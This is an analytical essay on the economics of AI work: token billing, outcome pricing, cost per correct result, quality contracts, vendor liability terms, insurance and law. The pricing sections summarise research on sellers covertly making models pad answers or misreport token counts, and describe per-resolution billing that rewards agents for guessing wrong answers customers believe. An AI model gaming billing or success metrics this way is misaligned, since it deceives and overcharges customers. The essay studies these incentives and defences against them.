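A release is a better sign of useful work than a pull request, because it means a team has decided the software is ready for users. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads had not risen to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

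If both percentages describe the same developers, coding activity rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, so each release involved a little more than twice as much activity. Some of the extra activity may be real improvement, because a release can contain more features than it used to, but some may be corrections or code that nobody releases. A team that writes code three times as fast still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

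A 30% increase in releases would still be a large gain if the releases were as good as before. The missing downloads are a reason to doubt that they were, but downloads don't measure correctness either. People may not need more software or may not have heard of it, even if it works well.

Uber had trouble finding the gain further along. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reports that Uber had used up its 2026 budget for Claude Code by April, and that its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said productivity and other benefits had not kept pace with spending on AI. In June the company limited each employee to $1,500 worth of tokens a month. Macdonald's statement doesn't prove there was no gain, because a benefit spread over a large company's products is hard to see in any one of them.

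Other executives are much more confident. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth. The Decoder points out that nobody has backed such claims with hard numbers. With tokens included, Huang's engineer costs 1.5 times as much as one without AI, so must produce at least 1.5 times as much correct and useful work to justify the expense. Bosworth's must produce at least twice as much. Counting pull requests would not show whether they do, for the reasons above.

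The gains may also be late, because companies bought the tools before reorganising the work around them. In the Boston Consulting Group survey, 66% of employees said they had little or no guidance on what to do with the time AI saved, and half were not spending it on other strategic projects. Hours that AI saves but nobody uses will not appear in releases or profit. Better management could change that without any change in the tools.

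This is plausible, but it could excuse any disappointing figure. A company can test it by following the teams that adopted AI first. They have had the most time to reorganise, so they should by now be releasing more changes that customers use and that the teams don't later revert. Amazon claims that productivity and delivery have risen on its "frontier teams". Figures for those teams' launches and reverts, from before and after they adopted AI, would support that claim far better than their token counts do.

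## Comparing prices by token, by outcome and by correct result

Teams often pay by the token, even though token counts are a poor guide to what they have achieved. At $5 per million tokens, the seller would earn $10 from the software feature in the previous section's example if the agent's code was right the first time, and $25 if the agent had to write a second version.

### How Copilot charges

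GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, used to measure usage in "premium requests", regardless of how long the answer was. On 1 June 2026 it switched all its plans to a monthly allowance of AI credits. GitHub calculates the credits used from the tokens the model reads, writes and reuses from stored context, at a listed rate for each model (GitHub, 2026). Customers on paid plans can buy more credits if they run out. The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026* reports that code completions use no credits, and that each plan includes credits worth its subscription price, which is $19 a month per user for businesses. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*, 100 such users share a pool of 190,000 credits, so one credit is worth a cent.

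According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, the cost of a request depends on the model and the number of tokens, so it is the same whether or not the code works. But until customers use up their allowance, GitHub earns the same subscription fee however long the answers are, and longer answers cost more to produce. It gains from extra tokens only when customers exceed their allowance, so any financial incentive to encourage long answers comes from its heaviest users.

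### What a seller could gain from more tokens

The seller of a model knows how the model produced an answer, but the customer sees only the answer and the bill. The seller can therefore profit from actions the customer can't observe, a problem economists call moral hazard. Three recent studies examine how a seller could exploit token billing. They show that sellers have an incentive to do so and that it is possible, but not that any named company does it.

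The simplest way for a seller to overcharge is to misreport the number of tokens, since the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

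They also asked whether making the seller publish the probability that the model gave to each token would prevent this. Many services restrict a model to its most likely next tokens, for example those that together make up 95% of the probability, so the customer could spot a token outside that set. Finding the longest split that still looks possible is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, but a dishonest seller doesn't need the longest one. The researchers wrote a program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is still possible, and reports the true count if it isn't.

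On 600 requests from Chatbot Arena, the program raised the token count of a small Llama model by up to 11.2% with a cut-off of 99%, by 1.8% with 95% and by 0.28% with 90%. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the program across a wide range of profit margins. The program worked when the model was set to choose words with unusual randomness, as in creative writing, so the gain would probably be smaller for code.

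Artola Velasco and colleagues recommend charging by the character. They prove that if a bill adds up a separate price for each token, those prices must depend on the characters in the text to remove the seller's incentive to misreport. Charging by the character would not stop a seller from making the answer longer. It would also be hard to apply to a model's hidden reasoning, because the customer cannot count the characters.

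A seller that counts tokens honestly can still charge more by making the model write longer answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tried five ways of doing this on four open models, from adding a hidden instruction to retraining the model. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long. With the hidden instruction, customers would have had little reason to complain about the answers, because accuracy rose slightly, from 77.9% to 79.8%, and another model judged 97% of them to be natural.

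The increases would be much smaller for longer work, because these questions were multiple-choice and could be answered in a few tokens. The researchers limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so the model with the largest increase, 720-fold, must have averaged fewer than six tokens in its ordinary answers.

Chen and colleagues also devised a test that customers can run. If a seller has already made a model long-winded, asking it to elaborate should add little. The test works as follows:

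1. The customer sends 20 questions twice, once as they stand and once with a request for a longer answer.
2. A question scores one point if the second answer is longer by no more than 60%, and two points if it is no longer at all.
3. If the three highest scores add up to at least three, the test flags the service.

On the four open models, the test flagged an honest service 0.02% of the time on average. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", that rose to 1.83%, and to 7.3% for one model. The researchers then tested 15 unnamed third-party services that offer OpenAI's GPT models and flagged seven. They caution that this doesn't prove deliberate inflation.

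Their results give another reason for caution. Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly three, the minimum for a flag. None of the four services offering the older GPT-4o mini was flagged, compared with seven of the 11 offering other models. This may be because newer models write full answers from the start, or respond less to a request for more. The researchers set the test's thresholds using open models, so running the test on OpenAI's own service would help show whether the seller or the model caused the flags.

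### When extra computation costs more than it is worth

More tokens can also improve an answer, but by an amount worth less than the tokens cost. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes two sellers who can each run a model briefly or let it reason at length. Both charge 25% more than their costs, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

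| | Accuracy | Seller's cost | Price | Customer's gain after paying | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A, brief | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| Seller A, long | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Seller B, brief | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 |
| Seller B, long | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

The customer chooses A in either case, because even A's long answers are a better deal than anything B offers. So A can pick the long answers and earn four times the profit. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 40 cents to the customer but cost 75 cents to produce, so the combined gain of A and the customer falls from $1.15 to $0.80.

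The customer does get more correct answers, but at too high a price, which is a different problem from paying for work that only looks right. Whether the price is too high depends on what a correct answer is worth. If a percentage point is worth more than 3.75 cents, the long answers are the better choice for both sides together. The example uses 2 cents per point, which values a correct diagnosis from a patient's medical records at only $2.

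Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that such a market settles into an equilibrium, where no seller can gain by changing only its own choice. If customers always take the best deal, the leading seller uses as much computation as it can while still beating the best offer a rival could make. The researchers then simulated markets on school maths problems. With nine small Llama and Qwen models, the combined gain could have been 19% higher than in equilibrium. With three reasoning models, the shortfall was only about 0.6%. The prices came from real sellers, but the researchers assumed the profit margin and the value of accuracy, so these figures do not measure waste in the actual market.

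They propose an auction instead, in which each seller bids a price and a level of quality. The customer pays the winner the value of its answers minus the gain the runner-up's bid offered. In the example, A would win with brief answers and receive $0.90. The combined gain would rise back to $1.15, but the customer's share would be $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 before. In the simulations, however, customers gained 29% more with the nine models and 2.8% more with the reasoning models.

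### What holds sellers back

Competition can help or hurt customers, depending on which prices they compare. If they compare prices per token, a dishonest seller could advertise $8 per million tokens instead of the usual $10 and report 1.25 times as many tokens as it used. Each answer would bring in as much as before, and the lower advertised price would attract more customers. Artola Velasco and colleagues warn that competition can strengthen the incentive to misreport in this way.

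If customers compare the cost of a finished job, a seller that pads its answers looks expensive. In the two-seller example, A could not have used the long answers if B had offered the customer a gain of 60 cents.

Falling prices reduce the amount customers lose when a seller pads its answers, although padding still earns the seller more per answer. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost of a correct answer to a hard mathematical problem roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

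Customers are best protected by measuring what they get, because sellers can compete on the price of a finished job only if customers know that price. Copilot's usage page used to show only a percentage of the user's budget, so business users without an individual budget couldn't see their monthly consumption until July, when GitHub's *Copilot users can now see AI credits used per billing cycle* (2026) announced a change. They still have to work out themselves how many working changes the credits bought. A spending limit caps the loss, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it can't reveal whether a seller has inflated the output.

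### Paying for an outcome

Charging by outcome removes the reason to pad, because the seller earns the same for a short answer as for a long one and nothing for an obvious failure. Companies that sell AI agents for customer service were early to try it. These agents answer questions about orders, refunds and accounts, and pass a conversation to the company's staff when they can't help. What the company pays for depends on how the contract defines success. In 2025, three of the best-known products used different definitions:

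| Product | What the company paid for | What happened if the customer wrote nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin | A resolution | It counted as resolved if the customer had left without asking for further help |
| Zendesk's AI agents | An automated resolution | It counted after 72 hours if a language model judged that the agent had dealt with the request |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | A conversation or, from May 2025, an action by the agent | The charge was the same |

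Fin cost $0.99 per resolution, while Agentforce cost $2 per conversation when it launched in 2024. Salesforce charged the $2 whether or not the agent solved the problem, so it was not really a price per outcome. Vendors revise such terms, so a buyer needs to read the definition in its own contract.

Silence often means that the problem is solved, since someone whose parcel is still missing is likely to come back. But people also stop writing because they have given up, decided to phone, or believed a wrong answer.

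Suppose a shop accepts returns for 60 days, but its AI agent tells a customer the limit is 30. She bought her faulty headphones 40 days ago, so she thanks the agent and keeps them. Fin's definition would count this as a resolution even if silence didn't qualify, because she accepted the answer. Zendesk's check could catch the mistake only if the model reading the conversation also had access to the shop's real policy. Without it, the model would have only a clear answer and a satisfied customer to go on.

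Paying per resolution can therefore reward guessing, as a benchmark that scores only accuracy does. Passing a question to staff earns the vendor nothing. If there are no refunds or lost contracts, a wrong answer also earns nothing when the customer disputes it, but it earns the full price when the customer believes it.

In this invented example, an agent faces 1,000 questions and can answer 600 correctly without guessing. It can pass the other 400 to staff or guess. If it guesses, it gets 100 right and 300 wrong. Customers believe 200 of the wrong answers and dispute the other 100, which go to staff.

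| | Passes them on | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 700 |
| Wrong answers that customers believe | 0 | 200 |
| Conversations that reach staff | 400 | 100 |
| Resolutions billed | 600 | 900 |
| Bill at $0.99 each | $594 | $891 |
| Bill per right answer | $0.99 | $1.27 |

Guessing earns the vendor another $297, including $198 for wrong answers. The shop may be pleased too, because its "resolution rate" has risen from 60% to 90% and its staff have 300 fewer conversations to handle. Neither figure shows that 200 customers received wrong information.

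A contract could make the vendor pay for wrong answers that the shop finds by checking a sample of conversations. Section 4 showed that a penalty of four times the reward, here $3.96 per wrong answer, makes guessing worthwhile only above 80% confidence. But if customers believe every wrong answer and the shop finds only one in ten, the vendor still collects $0.99 for each of the other nine. The penalty for each wrong answer found would have to be about $49 to have the same effect.

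### The price of a correct result

A buyer can compare any of these offers by the cost of each correct result. Erol and colleagues divide the price of an attempt by the chance that it is right, and call this the cost-of-pass. An attempt that costs $0.20 and is right half the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.40, because the buyer needs two attempts on average.

By this measure, the model with the lowest price per token is not always the cheapest to use. Erol and colleagues compared models from 2024 and early 2025, and assumed that the customer would hire a human expert for any problem where that was cheaper. A correct answer to a two-digit addition problem cost $0.000048 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and about 400 times as much with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. A correct answer to a problem from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, cost $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.85 with o1.

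The cost-of-pass has no separate term for checking, but somebody has to find out which attempts failed. If the customer checks every attempt and retries the failures, the formula becomes

price per correct result = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that are correct.

Suppose one model charges $0.20 per attempt and is right half the time, while another charges $1.00 and is right nine times in ten.

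| Cost of checking an attempt | $0.20 model, 50% right | $1.00 model, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.40 | $1.11 |
| $0.80 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $5 | $10.40 | $6.67 |
| $20 | $40.40 | $23.33 |

The cheaper model is better value only if each check costs less than 80 cents, which pays for 48 seconds of work at $60 an hour. If each check costs $5, the cheaper model would be worse value even if it were free, because two checks alone cost $10. At its current price and with $5 checks, it would have to be right 78% of the time to match the other model's value.

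Checking costs also affect which techniques are worth paying for. Erol and colleagues found that common ways of raising accuracy, such as asking a model several times and taking the most frequent answer, rarely justified their cost. That could change if a person checks the final answer. Suppose asking three times instead of once raises the price per question from $0.20 to $0.60 and the share of correct answers from 80% to 90%. Without checking, the price per correct answer rises from $0.25 to $0.67. If checking each final answer costs $5, the total price per correct answer falls from $6.50 to $6.22.

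The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which may be far from true when tasks differ in difficulty. If a model is right 90% of the time on half of a company's tasks and 10% on the rest, it averages 50%, so with the $0.20 model and $5 of checking, the formula gives a cost of $10.40 per task. But an easy task costs $5.78 and a hard one $52, for an average of $28.89. Erol and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating the cost for each problem before averaging. The customer should give up on a hard task after a few failures and have a person do it.

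The formula is also accurate only if the check makes no mistakes. A lenient check can make a model look cheaper than it is. Section 3 used an invented set of tests that passed 85% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. With those tests, 57.5% of the cheaper model's attempts would pass, so each accepted result would cost $9.04. Only 42.5% of the attempts would be both correct and accepted, so each correct accepted result would cost $12.24, before counting any damage from the wrong patches that passed. A company that knows only how many results it accepted will see the $9.04 figure.

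### Contracts that pay for measured quality

A large customer might negotiate a contract that pays for quality directly. A seller paid by the token has a reason to use more tokens, and it can also save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for. A contract that pays for quality could address this second moral hazard too.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a quality contract needs a measure that can tell good service from bad. A cheap measure, such as the length of an answer or the presence of certain keywords, will often be wrong, so a seller that pays for a good model will want more money to cover the risk of a bad mark. A careful review by a person is more accurate, but the customer has to pay for it.

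In one of their examples, a seller can use a good model at a cost of 1 or a useless one at no cost. The good model's work is worth 2 to the customer, who can't tell which model was used without an inspection that costs 1. If the two sides trusted each other, good work would leave them a combined gain of 1. Without that trust, the customer must pay 1 to cover the seller's costs and 1 for the inspection, which together equal the full value of the work and leave no gain.

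Their solution is an "adaptive contract", which starts with a cheap check and specifies which results lead to an expensive one. For example, a company that hires an AI agent to fix bugs could run a small set of tests first and a larger set only if the first results justify it.

Inspecting at random could save even more. In the example, the customer could inspect one job in 100 and pay 100 if the work is good. The seller would still receive an average of 1 per job, but inspection would cost an average of only 0.01 per job. In theory, the customer could always save more by making inspections rarer and payments larger, so there is no best contract. But the seller would have to trust the customer to carry out inspections that might lead to a very large payment. Saig and colleagues therefore also study contracts in which the customer can't commit to a rate of inspection, or in which an inspection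 can never increase the payment.

Another possibility is to give the seller a fixed share of the value of its work. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a seller that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens. They assume that quality rises with the number of tokens, but more and more slowly:

quality = M × (1 − e^(−kx)).

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs the seller c, measured in the same units as the value of the work, the seller will do nothing until its share exceeds

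τ = c / (M × k).

Above that point, it produces work of quality M × (1 − τ / share). If only one model is available, the customer keeps the most value by offering a share of √τ.

For example, if M is 90% and τ is 0.04, the customer should offer a 20% share, and the seller will then reach an accuracy of 72%. The customer and seller together would gain from using more tokens to reach 86.4%, but the seller would do that only if it kept the whole value. This contract therefore leads to too little computation, whereas token billing may lead to too much. If the seller can also choose a better, more expensive model, it may do so only when its share is large enough.

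Sreenivas and Larson tested this with results from six pairs of open models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simulated customers and sellers who learned by trial and error ended up close to the predicted contracts. But the test questions had known answers, and Sreenivas and Larson leave open how to measure quality. If the measure accepted wrong but convincing work, the seller would be paid to produce it under their contract.

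### How the right to leave can break a contract

Customers can usually cancel a subscription or move to another seller. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can undermine contracts that would work for a fixed period.

Suppose a contract covers ten tasks, each of which passes or fails, and the seller can use either a good model or a cheap one. The customer can encourage the seller to use the good model at the lowest expected cost by paying a large sum only if all ten tasks pass. But if the contract instead runs until the customer leaves after the first failure, it always ends with a failure, so the seller never gets paid. A seller that expects this will use the cheap model.

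Paying for each success can fail when the customer needs only one, such as a proof of a particular theorem. The customer leaves as soon as an attempt passes, so the seller gets one payment whichever model it uses and will prefer the model with the lower cost per success. In the benchmark data that Velasevic and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. If those are costs per attempt, one success costs the seller about 44 with Opus and 16 with Sonnet, so it will use Sonnet even if the customer asked for Opus.

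Whether this is a bad result depends on how much the customer spends on checking. By the formula above, the two models cost the same per correct result when a check costs about 78, nearly three times the cost of an attempt with Opus. If checks cost less than that, Sonnet is cheaper for the seller and customer combined, and the customer could negotiate a lower price in return for waiting for more attempts. If checks cost more, using Sonnet costs the customer more than it saves the seller.

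Velasevic and colleagues propose "anytime contracts", which give the seller a reason to use the better model no matter when the customer might leave. The payment depends on how well the full record of passes and failures fits the better model compared with the cheaper one. With the pass rates above, each pass is 1.22 times as likely with Opus as with Sonnet, and each failure is 0.78 times as likely. Multiplying together the factors for all the results gives the strength of the evidence that the seller used Opus rather than Sonnet.

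Evidence of this kind builds up slowly when two models are similar. Six passes in ten tasks would be only about 1.2 times as likely with Opus as with Sonnet, while 61 passes in 100 tasks would be about 11 times as likely. The harder it is to tell the models apart, the more money the customer must be prepared to pay to make the contract work. The best version of the contract also requires the customer to know how often each model passes. Velasevic and colleagues offer an approximation for customers who don't know this, and have tested their contracts on simulated data and benchmark results.

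## Tracing who pays for errors nobody caught

However a customer pays for AI work, some wrong results will get past every check and cause a loss later. Suppose a customs broker files import declarations for small companies. It uses an AI tool to read suppliers' invoices and choose the tariff code that sets the duty on each shipment. The tool's vendor charges the broker $1 per invoice and pays a model developer 30 cents of that. An employee of the broker checks every code and catches three in four errors. Each error that gets through holds up a shipment and costs $200 in storage and correction fees. (These numbers are invented.)

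| | |
|---|---|
| Invoices processed | 1,000 |
| Wrong codes (20%) | 200 |
| Errors the employee catches | 150 |
| Errors that reach customs | 50 |
| Loss at $200 each | $10,000 |
| Fees paid to the tool vendor | $1,000 |

If the vendor's contract caps its liability at its fees, the broker and the importers pay at least $9,000. The vendor can recover at most $300 of its own share from the developer if the developer has a similar cap.

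One of the 50 errors might be a shipment of ceramic water filters that the model classified as tableware. The developer could have caught the weakness by testing its model on customs work. The tool vendor could have compared the code with the product description, and the broker could have paid for a second check. The employee looked at the code and thought it was right. The importer knew what the goods were but probably never saw the code.

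### What the model developer owes

The developer probably owes nothing for the water filters, because it never promised a correct answer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or complete, so a wrong tariff code is not in itself a breach of contract. The customer has to decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first.

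Even if a customer could prove some other breach, Anthropic excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits and lost business. It caps its liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

OpenAI's terms are similar. The May 2025 edition of its services agreement made customers solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of output and set the same 12-month cap. OpenAI promised that its services would largely match their documentation, and it lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Fees were generally non-refundable, so a customer couldn't count on a refund for a wrong answer. A newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* records that OpenAI's business terms also exclude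 indirect losses.

Google Cloud's standard terms also cap its liability at 12 months' fees. Google warned in an older disclaimer for its office software, quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, that generated output might be inaccurate and was not designed to meet a customer's legal obligations.

The 12-month rule helps a regular customer who has one bad month. If the broker processes 1,000 invoices every month, it pays $12,000 a year, so the cap would be $12,000, more than a single month's loss of $10,000. But if every month is equally bad, the losses come to $120,000 a year, again ten times the cap.

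### Indemnities for copyright, not for mistakes

The most generous promise in these contracts is an indemnity, in which the developer agrees to pay if someone else sues the customer. All three developers limit their indemnity for output to intellectual property claims. If a photographer sues an advertising agency because an AI-generated picture copies her work, the developer may have to defend the agency and pay the damages. The indemnity doesn't cover the broker if an importer sues over a wrong tariff code.

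Anthropic covers claims that a customer's paid use of the service, or the output, violates someone's intellectual property rights. Its 12-month cap does not apply to this promise. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a similar indemnity for output. It does not apply if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored OpenAI's filtering or citation features, or modified the output. Google Cloud says its indemnity covers third-party intellectual property claims over both the output and the data used to train the model. The services it lists as covered include the Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform.

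Whether an AI's output is indemnified has no bearing on whether it is correct, but a buyer who sees "indemnified output" in a sales presentation could easily take it for a guarantee of quality.

The May 2025 agreement also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customers' own applications or content. If an importer sued OpenAI over the water filters, OpenAI could therefore ask the tool vendor to pay.

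### What the tool vendor passes on

The tool vendor is better placed than the developer to catch the error, because it sells the tool for a single purpose and can build checks for that purpose. But the vendor usually copies the developer's disclaimers into its own contracts. Anthropic requires its customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat this warning almost word for word.

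A supplier's protection against copyright claims may not reach the end customer. IPsoft, a software company whose AI features involve third-party providers, tells customers that it has not tested or verified outputs. It also does not cover intellectual property claims over output. Its customers may therefore have less protection than IPsoft gets from its own suppliers.

Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, has separate contracts for individuals and companies. In June 2025, it added a warning to the individual terms that suggestions may contain errors and that users bear all the risk of using them (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). Under the *Terms of Service*, users also agree not to rely on any suggestion "as a source of truth". The terms cap Anysphere's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is more. A programmer who pays $20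 a month could therefore recover at most $120, even if a faulty suggestion wiped out a client's database.

| | Promises accurate output? | Cap on liability | Indemnity for output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims |
| OpenAI, May 2025 edition | No | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims |
| Google Cloud | No | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims |
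| Anysphere, individual terms | No | Six months' fees or $100 | None |

Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* gives companies somewhat more protection. Anysphere promises that Cursor will largely perform as documented, and indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims over its suggestions. But it doesn't promise that a suggestion will be accurate or achieve the result the customer wanted. The disclaimer also protects Anysphere's "key technology providers", which include the companies that supply its AI models, so a customer would find it hard to claim on a warranty from the model's developer instead.

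Anysphere goes further for a feature that runs AI-written code without asking anyone first. Customers who turn it on accept all the risks, including outages, lost data and security holes, and must arrange their own testing and monitoring. In its November terms, OpenAI likewise holds users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising it in proportion to the possible consequences. This supervision is harder when users see less of the work.

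These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones. A few sellers charge only for successful outcomes, but as the previous section showed, they usually waive the fee for a failure without compensating the customer.

### When the error reaches a customer

That leaves the broker and the importer. The importer can claim its $200 from the broker, whose employee approved the code, unless their contract excludes such claims. A Canadian case shows one possible outcome.

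After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

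In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot, and that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the right policy through the link the chatbot provided. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

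The decision made Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot, bear the loss, but only after a customer noticed the error, kept a screenshot and brought a claim over a few hundred dollars, which most people wouldn't do. If five of the 50 importers claimed successfully, the broker would pay $1,000 and the other 45 importers would bear $9,000. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model.

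In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a review of the welfare system's rules for jobseekers to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the published report cited works that did not exist. In October the department published a corrected version, which removed an invented quotation from a court judgment and disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

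The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. If so, the false references did little direct damage, but readers could not use them to check the findings. Several people at Deloitte and in the department could have caught the errors by looking up the sources. An outside reader caught them instead, but the refund went to the department.

### Paying in time

Some errors never lead to a refund or a lawsuit because someone spends time catching them. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people for reporting security holes, and it began to receive reports, written with AI, of holes that did not exist.

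In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop", while only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Senders spent only a few minutes writing a prompt, but each report took three or four members of the security team at least half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours, for a minimum of 1.5 person-hours per report. With four slop reports for every real vulnerability, the team spent at least six person-hours on slop for each vulnerability it could fix.

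The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg objected to unchecked reports, not to AI. In October 2025 he described how the security researcher Joshua Rogers had used AI tools to search curl's code and sent in a long list of possible faults. These reports were good enough to be worth the team's time, and they led to about 50 corrections.

Similar costs arise inside companies, where people have more AI-written work to review than before. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, reports a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees. In the previous month, 40% said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Recipients spent an average of nearly two hours dealing with each instance, which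 the researchers valued at $186 a month per recipient. For a company with 10,000 employees, that would be about $9 million a year.

The survey is useful evidence that such repairs are common, but the $9 million estimate is much less certain. Respondents had to judge whether a colleague had used AI and remember how long the repair took, and METR's trial with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge how long they spend on AI work. The survey didn't compare these repairs with those needed for colleagues' poor work before AI, and the estimate doesn't subtract any time that AI saved the senders. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells training and coaching to employers.

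### What insurers cover

A deployer could insure itself against losses its suppliers won't cover, but some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer can exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, or only the advertising claims.

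These exclusions would make little difference to the customs broker. General liability policies mainly cover physical injury and damage, so they would rarely pay for a shipment held up by a wrong code. The broker would need professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for that kind of policy, broad enough to remove cover for nearly any claim connected with the use of AI. Many professional policies still don't mention AI, so the outcome of a dispute over one would depend on its general wording.

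Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI mistakes. In an example given by the Financial Times, the policy might pay out if a chatbot was right 95% of the time when the policy began and later dropped to 85%.

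A policy of this kind insures against an unexpected decline in performance, so it would not pay for the 50 tariff errors if the tool had always been wrong 20% of the time. The deployer still bears the losses from ordinary errors. The insurer and the customer also have to agree on how to measure accuracy. If they used a lenient test, the tool could get worse without its score falling.

### What European law adds

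Contracts can't take away every right, and the EU has strengthened the rights of people harmed by software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

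Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, which can be very hard with AI. A court may therefore order the company to disclose evidence. It may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. But liability caps between businesses generally remain valid, so a tool vendor that compensates an injured person may recover little from its model supplier.

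The directive covers three kinds of loss:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

Only people, not companies, can claim for these, and a purely financial loss doesn't count. The directive also treats software as a product but not information, such as the contents of an e-book. It is unclear how courts will treat a wrong answer from an AI system. If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives the wrong dose, the patient has a strong case. A person whose photo program deletes the family pictures may also have one. The importers have no case because they are companies with a financial loss. Moffatt's overpriced ticket, Deloitte's false references and the hours that curl's team lost would not qualify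 either.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims under national rules that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. Claimants would still normally have had to show fault, so developers would not have had to pay for every wrong answer. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Without it, people with financial losses have to rely on each country's contract and negligence law.

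### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI errors, so most claims depend on state law. Courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses, with exceptions that vary by state. Many states also have an "economic loss rule", which stops a buyer from using product liability law to recover a purely financial loss from a defective product. The buyer has to rely on the contract, which in the broker's case includes the tool vendor's disclaimer.

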